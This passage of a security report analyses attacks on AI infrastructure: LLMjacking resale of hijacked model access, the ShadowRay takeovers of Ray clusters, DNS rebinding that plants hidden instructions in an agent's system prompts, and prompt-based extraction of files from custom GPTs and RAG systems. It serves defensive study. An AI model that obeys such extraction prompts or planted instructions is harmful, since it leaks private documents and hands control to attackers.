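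GreyNoise used the past activity of the sending addresses to distinguish researchers from criminals. The two addresses behind most of the sessions it recorded had also tried to exploit more than 200 known flaws in other software, and GreyNoise concluded that a professional attacker was building a list of targets. An address's history is better evidence of intent than the harmless prompts, although an address can pass from one user to another.

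Zenity's reasoning is weaker. It acknowledges that researchers use the same techniques but infers a malicious campaign partly from the volume of requests, much of which came from two addresses. It also notes that security services had flagged nine of its ten busiest sources as suspicious or malicious. Yet it argues that the addresses in its account of the attack agents deserve more scrutiny because those services had not flagged them. If Zenity treats both flagged and unflagged addresses as suspicious, the flags do little to identify attackers.

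Some visitors may be victims. OffSeq's *The Coding-Agent Trap* summarises a case in which someone added a decoy to a service offering "free" language models. The decoy then received a real coding session, including the user's earlier conversation, output from their files and a list of the tools on their computer. The user probably did not know this material was going to a stranger's server, whose operator could have read it or sent back harmful instructions.

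### Should a decoy run a real model?

Hammouchi and Lenzini argue that a decoy should not run a real model. A real model costs money to run, and its varying answers make experiments harder to repeat. It also gives attackers the resource they came for. Their system, InferD, sends prepared replies and changes small details to make them less repetitive. The operating system blocks new outgoing connections, so a programming error cannot turn the decoy into a relay for attacks.

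Symantec did not need a working model to read the instructions of the agent that reached its decoy server, because the request contained all of them. A working model might have helped the agent plan attacks on real victims.

Visitors can recognise a decoy like InferD because it answers in milliseconds, eventually repeats itself and cannot solve a new problem. The other decoys' logs suggest that tests of reasoning are common, although Hammouchi and Lenzini expect only a small, sophisticated minority of visitors to run them. Sums made up about 11% of all requests in the Danish study, and Vectoral's visitors changed the numbers in their riddle. The people who run these tests are also the most likely to use a model if they find one.

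In eight weeks, InferD recorded no agent sessions with several steps. Hammouchi and Lenzini attribute this to the short trial on one server, but acknowledge that capable agents may detect the decoy and leave. Sysdig, however, watched its visitor spend hours developing a tool. Clark does not explain what answered the tool's requests, but a decoy that failed its first test would probably have lost this visitor much sooner.

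Ollure's realistic version can answer the most common tests without a model, but visitors can still identify it as a decoy by asking something its programmers did not expect. Its replies therefore need regular updates.

### Nothing to steal, and no proof of success

Most of these decoys contained no private documents, custom models or working keys, so they provide little evidence of what a thief would do after finding something valuable. InferD could recognise planted keys if anyone used them, but nobody did. Hammouchi and Lenzini explain that such keys must circulate where thieves look for them before anyone will use them.

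A decoy that gives intruders more to steal or use can record later stages of an attack. In October 2026 the security company Sekoia described an attack on its imitation of Flowise, a tool for building AI applications that connect models to databases and other services. The intruder stole credentials from the decoy and tried to use its AI agent to analyse information gathered about real targets. This was one intruder on one decoy, so it doesn't show how common such attacks are.

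Decoys also cannot measure how often attacks succeed. They may accept commands that an updated server would reject, and a request for a password file does not mean that a real server would have returned it. The file paths that Rapid7 found in model lists suggest that attackers make such attempts on real servers too, but do not show whether the attempts succeeded.

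## Operation Bizarre Bazaar: reselling hijacked model access

In December 2025 and January 2026, Pillar Security's decoys recorded about 35,000 attack sessions. In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) traced some of this activity to silver.inc, an online shop that sold access to language models for 40–60% less than the usual price. They concluded that the shop's operator found other people's model servers, tested them and resold access.

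### Scanning, checking and selling

In Cohen and Fogel's account, bots first search the internet for open Ollama and vLLM servers and similar services. A few hours later, other machines test these servers by trying placeholder keys like those in sample code, listing the available models and checking the quality of the answers. Silver.inc, which calls itself "The Unified LLM API Gateway", then sells access to more than 30 model providers. It advertised on Discord and Telegram and accepted cryptocurrency and PayPal. Its servers were in the Netherlands with a "bulletproof" host, which tolerates customers that other hosts would remove.

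The targets included test systems on public addresses and customer-service chatbots with no login or limit on requests. Attempts began within hours after a server appeared in Shodan or Censys, so opening a port for even a day is risky.

Pillar's average of 972 sessions a day implies a period of 36 days. A second version of Cohen and Fogel's report, published outside Pillar's domain, repeats that average but gives the period as 40 days, which would make the average 875. Neither version explains the difference, which is too small to affect the conclusions.

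The 35,000 sessions came from several groups, according to the second version, though SecurityWeek's *LLMs Hijacked, Monetized in 'Operation Bizarre Bazaar'* associates all of them with the operation. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign against servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools such as file systems and databases. Cohen and Fogel had not confirmed any connection between the two campaigns. They give no separate count for silver.inc, so its share of the 35,000 is unknown.

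### The evidence against silver.inc

The scanning and the checking are linked mainly by timing. Tests from machines tied to silver.inc followed public scanning by two to eight hours on average. Cohen and Fogel infer that the operator either runs scanners or reads results from Shodan and Censys. If the operator only reads public results, the first stage of the supposed criminal supply chain is a search engine that has no dealings with silver.inc.

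The evidence linking the checking to the shop is somewhat stronger. The address that tested the decoys is in the same block of 256 internet addresses as the shop. However, a host that tolerates abuse attracts many criminals, so two of its customers may be unrelated.

The shop's link to its operator is the best supported. Its administration page displayed "Hiii I'm Hecker", and Cohen and Fogel connect that alias with two others, Sakuya and LiveGamer101. They also connect the shop with nexeonai.com, whose domain has the same Cloudflare nameservers and email-authentication records. Cloudflare gives many unrelated customers the same nameservers, so that match alone is weak evidence. Rankiteo's *OpenAI and Ollama* gives more direct evidence, reporting that the shop marketed its platform as NeXeonAI.

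All this identifies an alias rather than a person. Neither Cohen and Fogel nor SecurityWeek quotes a reply from the operator. Later accounts add no independent evidence. Wiz's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (2026), an entry in the cloud security company's catalogue of incidents, lists only Pillar's report as a reference. Morin's *LLMjacking* (2026), a history of the practice from Sysdig, treats the case as confirming earlier predictions but repeats Pillar's findings.

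### Where the shop's models came from

A test purchase could have provided stronger evidence. If Pillar had bought access from the shop and its request had then reached one of Pillar's decoys, that would have clearly shown that the shop used hijacked servers. Cohen and Fogel's overview doesn't describe such a test.

It also doesn't explain how the servers the scanners were looking for could supply the models the shop sold. According to Rankiteo, the shop claimed to offer more than 50 models from major providers. Most open Ollama servers run small public models, and access to them would not provide answers from a commercial model whose weights the provider keeps private.

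Open chatbots could partly explain this. A company's chatbot often forwards questions to a commercial provider using the company's key, so a stranger who can reach the chatbot's server may be able to use the commercial model without seeing the key. The shop may also have used stolen keys or cheated its customers. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes middlemen who send requests for an expensive model to a cheaper one.

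Customers can't tell from a discount alone whether a reseller is selling stolen access. The DeepLearning.AI article also describes resellers who keep prices low by collecting free credits, reselling unused quotas, exploiting educational discounts or splitting a subscription among several users. These practices may break a provider's rules, but they don't leave a stranger to pay for the usage.

### From stolen cloud keys to Storm-2139

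Sysdig introduced the term LLMjacking on 6 May 2024 in *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024), which described an attack that used stolen cloud credentials. The attackers had obtained the credentials through a known flaw in Laravel, a framework for building websites. They intended to sell access to other criminals while the account's owner paid, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New 'LLMjacking' Attack Exploits Stolen Cloud Credentials*. MSSP Alert reports that Sysdig's researchers estimated such an attack could cost the victim more than $46,000 a day if it went undetected.

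At first, attackers used models that the victim had already activated. Later in 2024, Sysdig found them using stolen credentials to activate more models, so a company that had never used AI in its cloud account could receive a bill for it. CyberInsider reports that Sysdig raised its estimate of the victim's costs to more than $100,000 a day for expensive models such as Claude 3 Opus. On 11 July 2024, Sysdig recorded over 85,000 requests to Bedrock, Amazon's service for using models from several developers. Some users wanted free access for themselves, while others were getting around bans or sanctions.

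The security company Permiso used its own decoy to find that attackers were using stolen access to run chatbots without the usual safeguards. The attackers got in with Amazon keys that people had leaked on sites such as GitHub, where programmers share code. SoS-VO's *'LLM Hijacking' of Cloud Infrastructure Uncovered by Researchers* describes how the attackers first checked which models were available and requested access to others. Morin adds that some attackers put several stolen accounts behind a proxy, which hid the credentials from the people using the accounts. A reseller needs to hide the keys because a customer who saw one could use it without paying the reseller.

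In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unnamed alleged resellers over abuse of its Azure OpenAI Service, and the court allowed it to seize a website they used, as TechRadar's *Microsoft names cybercriminals who created explicit deepfakes* reports. In February 2025, Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) announced an amended complaint that named some of the defendants. The named defendants included four developers from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, according to Axios' *Microsoft identifies developers it says evaded AI guardrails* (2025).

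Microsoft alleges that the network, which it calls Storm-2139, used customers' credentials to enter their accounts, bypassed the models' safeguards and sold access. The sellers also supplied instructions for producing harmful material, including sexual images of celebrities made without their consent. Hackread's *Microsoft Disrupts Storm-2139 for LLMjacking and Azure AI Exploitation* reports that the credentials came from publicly available sources.

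These are allegations in a civil case, but Microsoft was better placed to investigate than Pillar because it ran the service that the stolen credentials gave access to, and so could examine activity in its customers' accounts. Pillar could see what reached its decoys and what the shop advertised, but not what happened in between.

People were also selling stolen logins for ordinary chatbot accounts before anyone used the term LLMjacking. In Axios' *AI accounts become the new attack surface* (2026), Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike dates this trade to late 2022. Much of it depends on infostealers, malicious programs that collect saved passwords and login sessions from a victim's computer.

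### The bills that Mandiant saw

Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2 November 2026) draws on cases handled by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. The victims were financial, retail, technology and transport organisations in the Americas and the Asia-Pacific region. Muncaster's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (2026) reports that some incurred more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day, and that the total at some organisations reached $1 million before they cut off access.

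These figures are better evidence of harm than Sysdig's projections because they come from real incidents. They are probably higher than a typical victim's charges, though, since organisations are more likely to call in outside investigators after a serious incident. A provider may also waive part of a fraudulent bill.

The attackers took keys from public GitHub repositories, stole other credentials and hijacked login sessions. They then gave themselves more permissions and looked for further keys. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that in several incidents the attackers activated language models the victim had never used. One group, which Google calls UNC6993, tried to create additional keys and quickly ran up more than $100,000 in charges.

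Another attacker signed victims up for pay-per-use access to expensive models. To get around request limits, the attacker kept creating and deleting temporary accounts, a method Google calls "burn and rotate". The attacker also watched the victims' billing pages to track the cost. In one case, attackers made more than 500,000 calls to models in less than eight hours, or at least 17 a second.

TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* says that costs can reach six figures in six minutes. The passages it quotes from Google don't support this, and Muncaster quotes Google referring to hours and a single day.

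Google found one group breaking into accounts and another selling the access, which it calls "LLM Mixers". These sellers combine stolen credentials behind a gateway, measure each customer's use and hide where requests come from. One such service could sell unlimited use for about $60 a month because it shifted the model costs, nearly $1 million, to a victim.

In *LLMjacking*, David (2026) names a service with a $60 plan, Jet Night, which is probably the one Sugue describes. David writes that Google "believes" Jet Night runs on stolen keys, so Sugue's account may be more definite than the evidence allows.

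In September 2026 John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told the *Financial Times* that criminal markets offered even larger discounts, of up to 97%. That would reduce a $200 monthly subscription to $6. A Chinese account of the interview, 龙玥 (Long Yue)'s *黑客盯上AI“金矿”* ("Hackers target AI's 'gold mine'"), adds that some sellers promised a free replacement if a provider blocked the account.

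Criminals also use cheap access for other crimes, such as running attack agents, as visitors to the decoys tried to do. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold model access.

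### A day on an open server and a day on a stolen key

The owner of an open server loses hardware time and electricity, and the machine's speed limits both. The owner of a stolen key pays for every token, and because the provider can process many requests at once, only the quota set by the provider or customer limits the bill.

The prices in this example are round numbers for illustration, since actual prices vary by model, provider and country. Suppose strangers use a desktop computer for 24 hours, adding 350 watts to its power use. The extra 8.4 kilowatt-hours would cost $1.68 at $0.20 each. At the 61 tokens a second in Ollama's example, the machine would produce about 5.3 million tokens. A server rented at $2 an hour would cost $48 for the day, but the owner would have paid that anyway, so the loss is the work the owner could not do while strangers were using the machine.

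Suppose an attacker has a key for a commercial model that costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. A request with 10,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens would cost 7.5 cents, 5 cents for the input and 2.5 cents for the output. At the rate in Google's case, 500,000 requests in eight hours, the total would be $37,500 for the eight hours and $112,500 for a full day.

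| What the attacker uses | Assumptions for 24 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's desktop | 350 extra watts at $0.20 per kilowatt-hour | $1.68 |
| Rented server | $2 an hour | $48, which the owner pays with or without strangers |
| Stolen key, short requests | 1.5 million calls, each with 100 tokens of input and 100 of output | $4,500 |
| Stolen key, long requests | 1.5 million calls, each with 10,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output | $112,500 |

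The last two rows have the same number of requests, but one bill is 25 times the other. The number of requests is therefore a poor guide to cost unless their length is also known. Agents' requests are usually long, so they are especially expensive.

The example also suggests that a small open server is worth little to a reseller. If customers could buy a similar model's output legally for $0.20 per million tokens, the desktop's daily output would be worth about $1.05. A shop selling it at half price would earn around 50 cents a day. A large server, or one that forwards requests to a paid service such as Ollama's cloud, would be worth more.

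Muncaster reports that Google expects criminals to favour LLMjacking over hijacking computers to mine cryptocurrency. Mining charges build up gradually, but a stolen key can produce a large bill within hours.

### Limiting the bill

Cohen and Fogel recommend requiring a login on every endpoint of an open server and limiting the rate of requests. They also suggest alerts for when a request uses a placeholder key or when requests for several AI products come from one address. Blocking silver.inc's address range is easy, but works only until the operator moves to another host. A public chatbot cannot always require a login, so its owner should limit how much each visitor can use.

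These measures don't protect an account whose key has leaked elsewhere. For that, the owner needs to set limits with the provider that bills the account. Google recommends spending caps, quotas for each model and keys restricted to the necessary models and uses.

A spending cap needs to stop the service, because if it only sends a warning, the charges continue until somebody acts. The warning may also come late, since cloud providers often take hours, and sometimes a day or more, to process usage into billing data. In the example with long requests, an eight-hour delay would allow $37,500 in charges before the first figures appeared. Even a cap that stops the service may allow some overspending if it relies on the same delayed data. Stopping the service also cuts off legitimate users, so an attacker could exhaust the budget to shut down the company's application.

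Quotas on requests or tokens work sooner because the provider can count use as it happens. A quota of 100 requests a minute would reduce the daily cost in the long-request example from $112,500 to $10,800. The quota must apply to the whole organisation or project because the "burn and rotate" attacker evaded limits by creating new accounts. Ordinary keys should not be able to create accounts or other keys, raise quotas or activate models. An organisation that doesn't use language models in its cloud account can block them, which would address the cases where the victim had never activated them.

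Morin recommends short-lived keys. A key that expires in an hour is little use to someone who finds it in a public repository the next day, and a reseller would have to keep replacing it. But an intruder who still controls the system that issues the keys can get new ones. Google also recommends scanning code repositories for exposed secrets and using a login method that resists phishing. After a theft, the owner should revoke the original key and look for any accounts, keys or services that the intruder added.

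Alerts on unusual use can catch what the other controls miss, especially if they track requests and newly activated models as well as cost. Morin advises security and finance teams to review unexpected spending together, since either might otherwise assume the increase is legitimate. Hultquist warns that this mistake is most likely just after a company introduces AI, when a sudden rise in use seems normal. With little past use for comparison, the company may have to base its first limits on the workload it expects from its own applications.

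## ShadowRay: GPU clusters taken over through an open job interface

A stranger who reaches an open Ray cluster can take control of its machines, because Ray runs the programs its users submit. This is more access than customers of a shop like silver.inc get, since they receive only a model's answers. Criminals have exploited open Ray clusters in two known campaigns, both reported by Oligo Security, which calls the weakness ShadowRay.

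### Running submitted code is Ray's purpose

Ray is an open-source framework that spreads work over a group of machines, or cluster. Developers use it to train and serve models, since the largest models don't fit in one machine's memory. A user submits a job to the cluster, and Ray decides which machines, or nodes, run each part. The job can be a Python program or any command the operating system accepts. Ray's job interface shares a port with its dashboard, a web page that shows what the cluster is doing.

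For years Ray did not check who was submitting a job. Anyone who could reach the job interface's port could run programs of their choice on the machine (remote code execution) without exploiting a bug. Saglam (2026), writing for Ray's maker, Anyscale, in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, says the interface executes submitted code by design because that is Ray's purpose.

An open Ollama server exposes only a fixed set of operations on models, so an attacker needs another vulnerability to run their own programs. On an open Ray cluster, an attacker can read files and start programs with the first request.

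### The 2024 campaign

In late 2023, the security companies Bishop Fox and Protect AI and the researcher Sierra Haex reported five flaws in Ray. Anyscale fixed four in version 2.8.1. It disputed the fifth, the missing check on the job interface (CVE-2023-48022), which has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised*, published in March 2024, describes hundreds of hacked clusters, each with many nodes. The victims included universities and medical and video analytics companies. Most of the clusters Oligo identified already contained a cryptocurrency miner or a reverse shell, which is a connection from the victim's machine that lets the attacker run commands on it.

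The best evidence of theft is Ray's own job history, which shows that attackers repeatedly read password hashes, scrambled passwords that a thief can try to crack. Oligo also found keys that the attackers could reach for databases, cloud accounts, Slack, OpenAI, the payment service Stripe, and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. This doesn't prove that anyone used the keys. Thieves could have resold the OpenAI access, as silver.inc's operator allegedly did with access to other people's servers, and used the Hugging Face keys to replace a company's models with altered ones.

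Oligo's claim that the attacks had lasted at least seven months needs some caution. The first miner it noticed dates from 21 February 2024. It got the earlier start date, 5 September 2023, from records of an internet address accepting connections on the relevant port, which doesn't show that a break-in had happened.

Oligo also estimates that the affected machines could be worth almost $1 billion. It cites a top price of $858,480 a year to rent one machine from Amazon, and about 1,160 machines at that price would add up to the total. The estimate is for the value of the hardware. The attackers probably earned far less, although one ranked 148th among 3,216 miners in a shared mining pool.

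### The return in November 2025

*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a second campaign by different attackers, who used the name IronErn440. It reports more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first report. A caption in the same article calls the growth tenfold, which would put the earlier number above 20,000. The 230,000 figure comes from Shodan and includes decoys, and it is not a count of victims or separate clusters. Lumelsky and Elbaz confirmed that some of the servers were vulnerable or hacked, but they do not say how many.

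The campaign spread in four steps:

1. The attackers sent a small test job to Ray dashboards across the internet. The job made the machine contact a callback service, which told the attackers that the server had run their command.
2. They sent a larger program to the servers that had responded. It measured the cluster's processors and graphics chips and requested about 60% of them.
3. The program used Ray's own scheduler to start a copy on every working node. The attackers needed no further flaw or password to move between machines.
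4. The hijacked cluster began sending test jobs to other Ray dashboards.

Lumelsky and Elbaz call the result a self-propagating botnet, a network of hijacked machines that recruits new ones. But they also describe the attacker sending the larger program after seeing a callback. They believe this step was automated, partly because the attackers recovered quickly from takedowns. The hijacked machines fetched updates every 15 minutes from GitLab, a code-sharing site, until GitLab removed the attackers' account on 5 November. By 10 November the attackers were using GitHub, a similar site. When GitHub blocked them on 17 November, they opened a new account within two hours.

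The attackers again used the hijacked machines mainly for mining. They disguised their miner as a system service, killed rival miners and blocked the pools those miners used. On one machine with Nvidia chips, a program had taken 23.9 gigabytes of graphics memory while Ray's dashboard showed the chips as idle, so an operator who relied on the dashboard would have missed it. The attackers also used hijacked machines to flood other servers, possibly those of competing mining pools, with connections.

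One hijacked cluster had more than a thousand nodes and would cost $3 million to $4 million a year to rent. That is at most about 46 cents an hour for each node, while Lumelsky and Elbaz price a single Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics chip, at $3 to $4 an hour. Most of the nodes were therefore probably ordinary machines without such chips, which suggests that an open Ray cluster is worth taking over even for its CPUs alone.

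The attackers copied database credentials, including some that gave full control over a live application's database. Another server gave access to a 240-gigabyte archive of a company's source code, models and datasets. Lumelsky and Elbaz found custom models on other machines too. They say attackers could have stolen these files, but do not show that anyone did.

### Who should supply the login?

Anyscale maintained that Ray is meant to run on a network where the operator trusts every user, and that Ray's documentation says so. Tenable's *CVE-2023-48022* reproduces the official description of the flaw, which includes this objection. Anyscale accepted that a login would be useful but postponed it, because adding one was complex and could break existing systems.

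Oligo Security answered that the dispute put operators at risk. Many scanning tools look for catalogued flaws but skip disputed ones, and Google's database of open-source flaws did not list this one. The experts Oligo consulted had never heard of it. Many ready-made setups for running Ray in the cloud also made the dashboard listen on every network interface, so people could expose a cluster by following an example.

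Oligo sells software that monitors running programs, so it benefits from the claim that other tools miss the problem. A simple test from outside the network can find an open Ray port, and Anyscale released a tool for this. By November 2025, Google's database also listed the flaw. But there was still no fixed version to install, so operators who got a scanner warning could not fix the flaw by updating.

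Anyscale was right that Ray is meant to run code, but Ray can do that and still check who sends the code, as Anyscale showed by adding a check itself. *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025) announced the change three days after Oligo's second report. The check requires each machine and user to present a token, a secret string shared by the whole cluster. The announcement implied that the check would be on by default, but version 2.52.0, released that month, left it off. VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* treats that default as a new flaw.

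Ray is introducing token authentication by default in stages. According to its documentation, version 2.59 creates a token automatically when a program starts a cluster on its own machine. When an operator starts a cluster from the command line, Ray uses authentication only if a token already exists. Otherwise it prints a warning and starts without authentication. From version 2.61, a cluster will not start from the command line without a token unless the operator has explicitly turned authentication off.

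That stricter rule matters most for the large clusters that ShadowRay's attackers sought, but it hasn't reached them yet. The newest version listed in *ray*, pepy.tech's page of download statistics, is 2.59.0, from 2 October 2026. Version 2.56.1 alone made up 14% of the quarter's downloads, so many clusters will probably run without a login for some time. Companies that package Ray for others can add protections sooner. Red Hat's own Ray platform includes network isolation, authentication and access control by default.

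Ollama relies on a proxy to handle logins. LeakIX reports that Ollama's founder turned down a working password check in September 2024 and recommended a proxy "for the time being". The interface still had no login in August 2026, even though the missing check is listed as CVE-2025-63389. Ollama has a better case for omitting a login than Ray had, because its interface is not meant to run a caller's programs. LeakIX counters that without a login, anyone who can reach a server can also exploit the next flaw researchers find in it.

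### A web page that reaches a local server

Both projects have told operators to keep their servers on a trusted network. Itach and Luz (2026), in *Drive-By Agent Hijacking*, showed how an attacker could get around that advice without connecting to the victim's network. They studied NemoClaw, an Nvidia tool that runs an AI agent in a container and can use Ollama as its model server. A container cannot reach a server that listens only on 127.0.0.1, so NemoClaw made Ollama listen on every interface. It then told the user that Ollama was running on "localhost", which suggests that only programs on the same machine could reach it.

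The attack uses DNS rebinding. DNS translates a site's name into a network address, and browsers compare names to decide whether a page may read a server's replies. After the victim opens a page on the attacker's site, the attacker changes the site's DNS record to point to 127.0.0.1, which is the victim's own machine. The page then sends another request to the same name. The browser allows it, but the request goes to the Ollama server on the victim's machine. A home router doesn't block it because the connection starts inside the network.

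Ollama normally blocks this attack by rejecting browser requests for any hostname that is not local. It skips this check when it is set to accept connections from other machines, as it was in NemoClaw. The remaining check compares the page's site with the requested hostname, which does not stop the attack because both belong to the attacker.

The page could then use every operation described at the start of this report, including those that delete or replace models. Itach and Luz used this access to change the model's prompt template, so that Ollama added a hidden instruction to every system prompt the agent sent. The change remained after the victim closed the page. Running the agent in a container offered little protection, since the agent could still use any code repositories and company systems its owner had connected.

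The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) reports that Nvidia fixed the problem on macOS and Linux in version 0.0.35. One Windows installation method had only a warning. Nobody had reported a real attack by 25 August, and Itach and Luz had tested the full sequence only on macOS with Firefox.

Ray had a similar flaw, CVE-2025-62593, with worse consequences. Ray tried to block web pages by rejecting requests labelled as coming from a browser, but Firefox and Safari let a page change that label. A malicious page or advertisement could use this, together with DNS rebinding, to run commands on a developer's computer. Version 2.52.0 fixed the flaw. On 17 August 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* reports that federal agencies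 had until 20 August to update or stop using the software.

Keeping the cluster on a private network therefore stops the internet-wide searches behind both ShadowRay campaigns, but not a request from a browser already inside the network. Requiring a login stops that request, because the attacker's page cannot read or guess the token.

### What each network defence stops

| Defence | What it stops | What can still get through |
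|---|---|---|
| Listening only on 127.0.0.1 | Direct connections from other machines | Programs on the same machine, proxies without a login, and web pages if the server's own checks fail |
| Private network or firewall | Scans and job requests from the internet | An infected computer, a guest or a browser inside the network |
| Login on the server or a proxy | Anyone without the secret, including a malicious web page | Someone with a stolen token, or a connection that avoids the proxy |
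| Limits on outgoing connections | Callbacks, downloads, reverse shells and mining traffic | The attacker's first job, and anything its output reveals |

A proxy protects a server only if every request has to pass through it. In the repaired NemoClaw design, Ollama listens on 127.0.0.1, and containers reach it through a proxy that requires a token. If Ollama still listened on every network interface, an attacker could connect to Ollama's port directly and bypass the proxy.

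Ray's tokens never expire, and Ray sends them over an unencrypted web connection, so anyone who can read the traffic can copy one. Ray's documentation recommends encrypting the traffic with a proxy, a VPN or a secure tunnel. The whole cluster shares one token, so anyone who steals it can run anything a legitimate user could. Saglam therefore recommends using both isolation and authentication, and restricting network access as tightly as the work allows.

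Limits on outgoing connections would have disrupted most of the second ShadowRay campaign, because the test job could not have reported back and the miner could not have reached its pool. But the attackers kept their programs on GitLab and GitHub, which many development teams need to reach, so a list of permitted sites that included these two would have let the downloads through. The attackers also read error messages in Ray's job history and used them to correct their programs. They could use the job history to retrieve stolen data too, without any new outgoing connection.

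None of these measures removes an attacker who is already inside. In the second campaign, the attackers added their own login keys to hijacked machines and scheduled the miner to reinstall itself. After closing the port, the operator therefore also has to rebuild the nodes and replace their keys, as with a compromised Ollama server.

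## Extracting private documents by questioning a retrieval system

ShadowRay's attackers could read files because they controlled the machines, but someone who can only question a RAG system may still be able to copy its documents, a few passages at a time. In *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used 100 questions to copy about 42% of a novel from one commercial chatbot. Another 100 questions to a second chatbot yielded 3% of a much larger collection of Wikipedia articles.

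### Retrieving a passage and repeating it

To extract a private passage, an attacker must get the system to retrieve it and the model to repeat it. One message can do both. Part of the message is a question or some text on a topic, which determines what the database returns. The rest is an instruction to copy out the retrieved passages. Since the passages and the message reach the model in one prompt, a model trained to follow instructions may copy them out.

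Qi and colleagues first tried the method on systems they built themselves. They collected 1,165 Wikipedia articles (1.57 million words) created after 1 November 2023, so that the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. They took their topics from 230 questions in an older public collection. The questions had little to do with the articles, but the database still returned passages because a basic retrieval system returns its nearest matches even when none is close.

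Qi and colleagues compared each answer with the retrieved passages using ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. A score of 100 means a complete match. The ten models scored between 46 (SOLAR-10.7B) and 99 (Qwen1.5-Chat-72B). Qi and colleagues conclude that larger models leak more, and the three sizes of Llama 2 fit this, with scores of 80, 84 and 90. The pattern is weaker across model families, since Vicuna-13B scored below both 7-billion-parameter models. Training in following instructions had a much clearer effect, raising the score by about 66 points on average in the four models that they compared with versions without it.

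These scores measure how faithfully a model repeats what the database returned, not how much of the collection an attacker would obtain.

### Twenty-five custom GPTs

OpenAI's custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that people set up with their own instructions and files. The GPTs either refused the simple request to copy or returned nothing. Qi and colleagues then got the GPTs to reveal their instructions, which described a built-in tool for searching the uploaded files. When the researchers asked a GPT to run that tool and display the complete result, it did.

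All 25 GPTs selected from OpenAI's store, in fields such as law, finance and medicine, disclosed text from their files. Seventeen did so after one request and the other eight after two, disclosing about 750 words per request. The 100% success rate means that every GPT disclosed something. It does not measure how much of a GPT's files a persistent visitor could copy.

Qi and colleagues tested this on two more GPTs. They asked one, which contained the Harry Potter novels, 100 questions covering each chapter of the first book, and recovered 41.73% of that book's 77,000 words. The other contained their Wikipedia collection. They had this GPT write 100 questions about its own knowledge, and recovered 3.22% of the collection.

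The second attack produced more text, about 50,500 words against 32,100. The shares differ so much mainly because the Wikipedia collection is 20 times as long as the book. At 750 words a request, 100 requests would yield about 75,000 words, which is nearly the whole book but less than 5% of the Wikipedia collection. The tests date from March 2024, so custom GPTs may behave differently now. Qi and colleagues suggest that copyright owners could also use this kind of questioning legitimately, to find out whether a system contains their work.

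Leaking even a small share of the stored documents can still do harm, because an attacker may want only one person's phone number. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good and The Bad*, tested the same kind of two-part message on 500,000 emails from the energy company Enron. With random web text as the topic, 250 messages to a system using GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 208 close copies of stored text, equivalent to about 0.04% of the emails. When they replaced the random text with phrases that often come before personal details such as phone numbers, another 250 messages extracted 205 pieces of personal information.

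### How many questions a copy takes

If a collection has N passages and the system returns k of them per question, an attacker needs at least N/k questions, rounded up, to retrieve them all. With 1,000 passages and ten per question, the minimum is 100, and the attacker will need more if any question returns a passage they have already seen.

Repeated passages quickly raise the number of questions needed. If each question returned ten passages at random, it would have a 99% chance of missing any given passage. After q questions, the expected share retrieved would be 1 − (1 − k/N)^q, or 1 − 0.99^q in this example. The minimum of 100 questions would retrieve only 63% of the collection on average. Reducing the expected number of missing passages below one would take 688 questions.

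Real retrieval produces far more repeats than this, because similar questions return the same passages and some passages are the best match for hardly any question. Zeng and colleagues' other collection contained 200,000 conversations between patients and doctors. They sent 250 messages and retrieved two passages for each. Of the 500 results, 331 were different conversations and 169 were repeats. Random selection from a collection that large would have produced about one repeat.

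*Connect the Dots* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack with the same numbers as the example, using four collections of 1,000 documents and a system that returned ten documents per question.

| Share of documents retrieved | Minimum questions | Random retrieval | Questions in Yao and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70 | 120 | 568 to 4,040, depending on the collection |
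| 90% | 90 | 230 | 1,753 to 3,330 on three collections; not reached within 5,000 on the fourth |

An owner can slow an attacker down by returning fewer passages. On the hardest collection, Yao and colleagues retrieved more than 60% of the documents in 1,000 questions when the system returned 20 at a time, but only about 28% when it returned five. Legitimate users may also get worse answers, since the model has less material to work from.

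### Choosing the next question from the last answer

Because repeats waste so many questions, later methods use each answer to choose the next question. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026), a study of attacks on the stored memories of AI agents, describes one of these methods, RAG-Thief. A small language model on the attacker's machine predicts what text might come before and after each stolen passage, and the attacker uses these predictions as the next questions. According to Yao and colleagues, the predictions tend to drift away from the collection's contents.

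*Pirates of the RAG* (Di Maio, Cosci and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that keeps a list of topics found in the passages it steals. It favours topics that have led to new material, downgrades those that return duplicates, and stops when every topic is exhausted. The program runs on a home computer with a one-billion-parameter model.

Di Maio and colleagues tried the program on three chatbots with 1,000 passages each. After 300 rounds it had recovered 56%, 20% and 27% of the passages, and when it ran until it stopped by itself, it recovered 96%, 79% and 89%. One round can take several requests, because the program tries up to four wordings of the command to copy. The researchers count a passage as leaked if the stolen copy scores at least 50 on ROUGE-L, and they acknowledge that such a copy could lack the private part of the passage.

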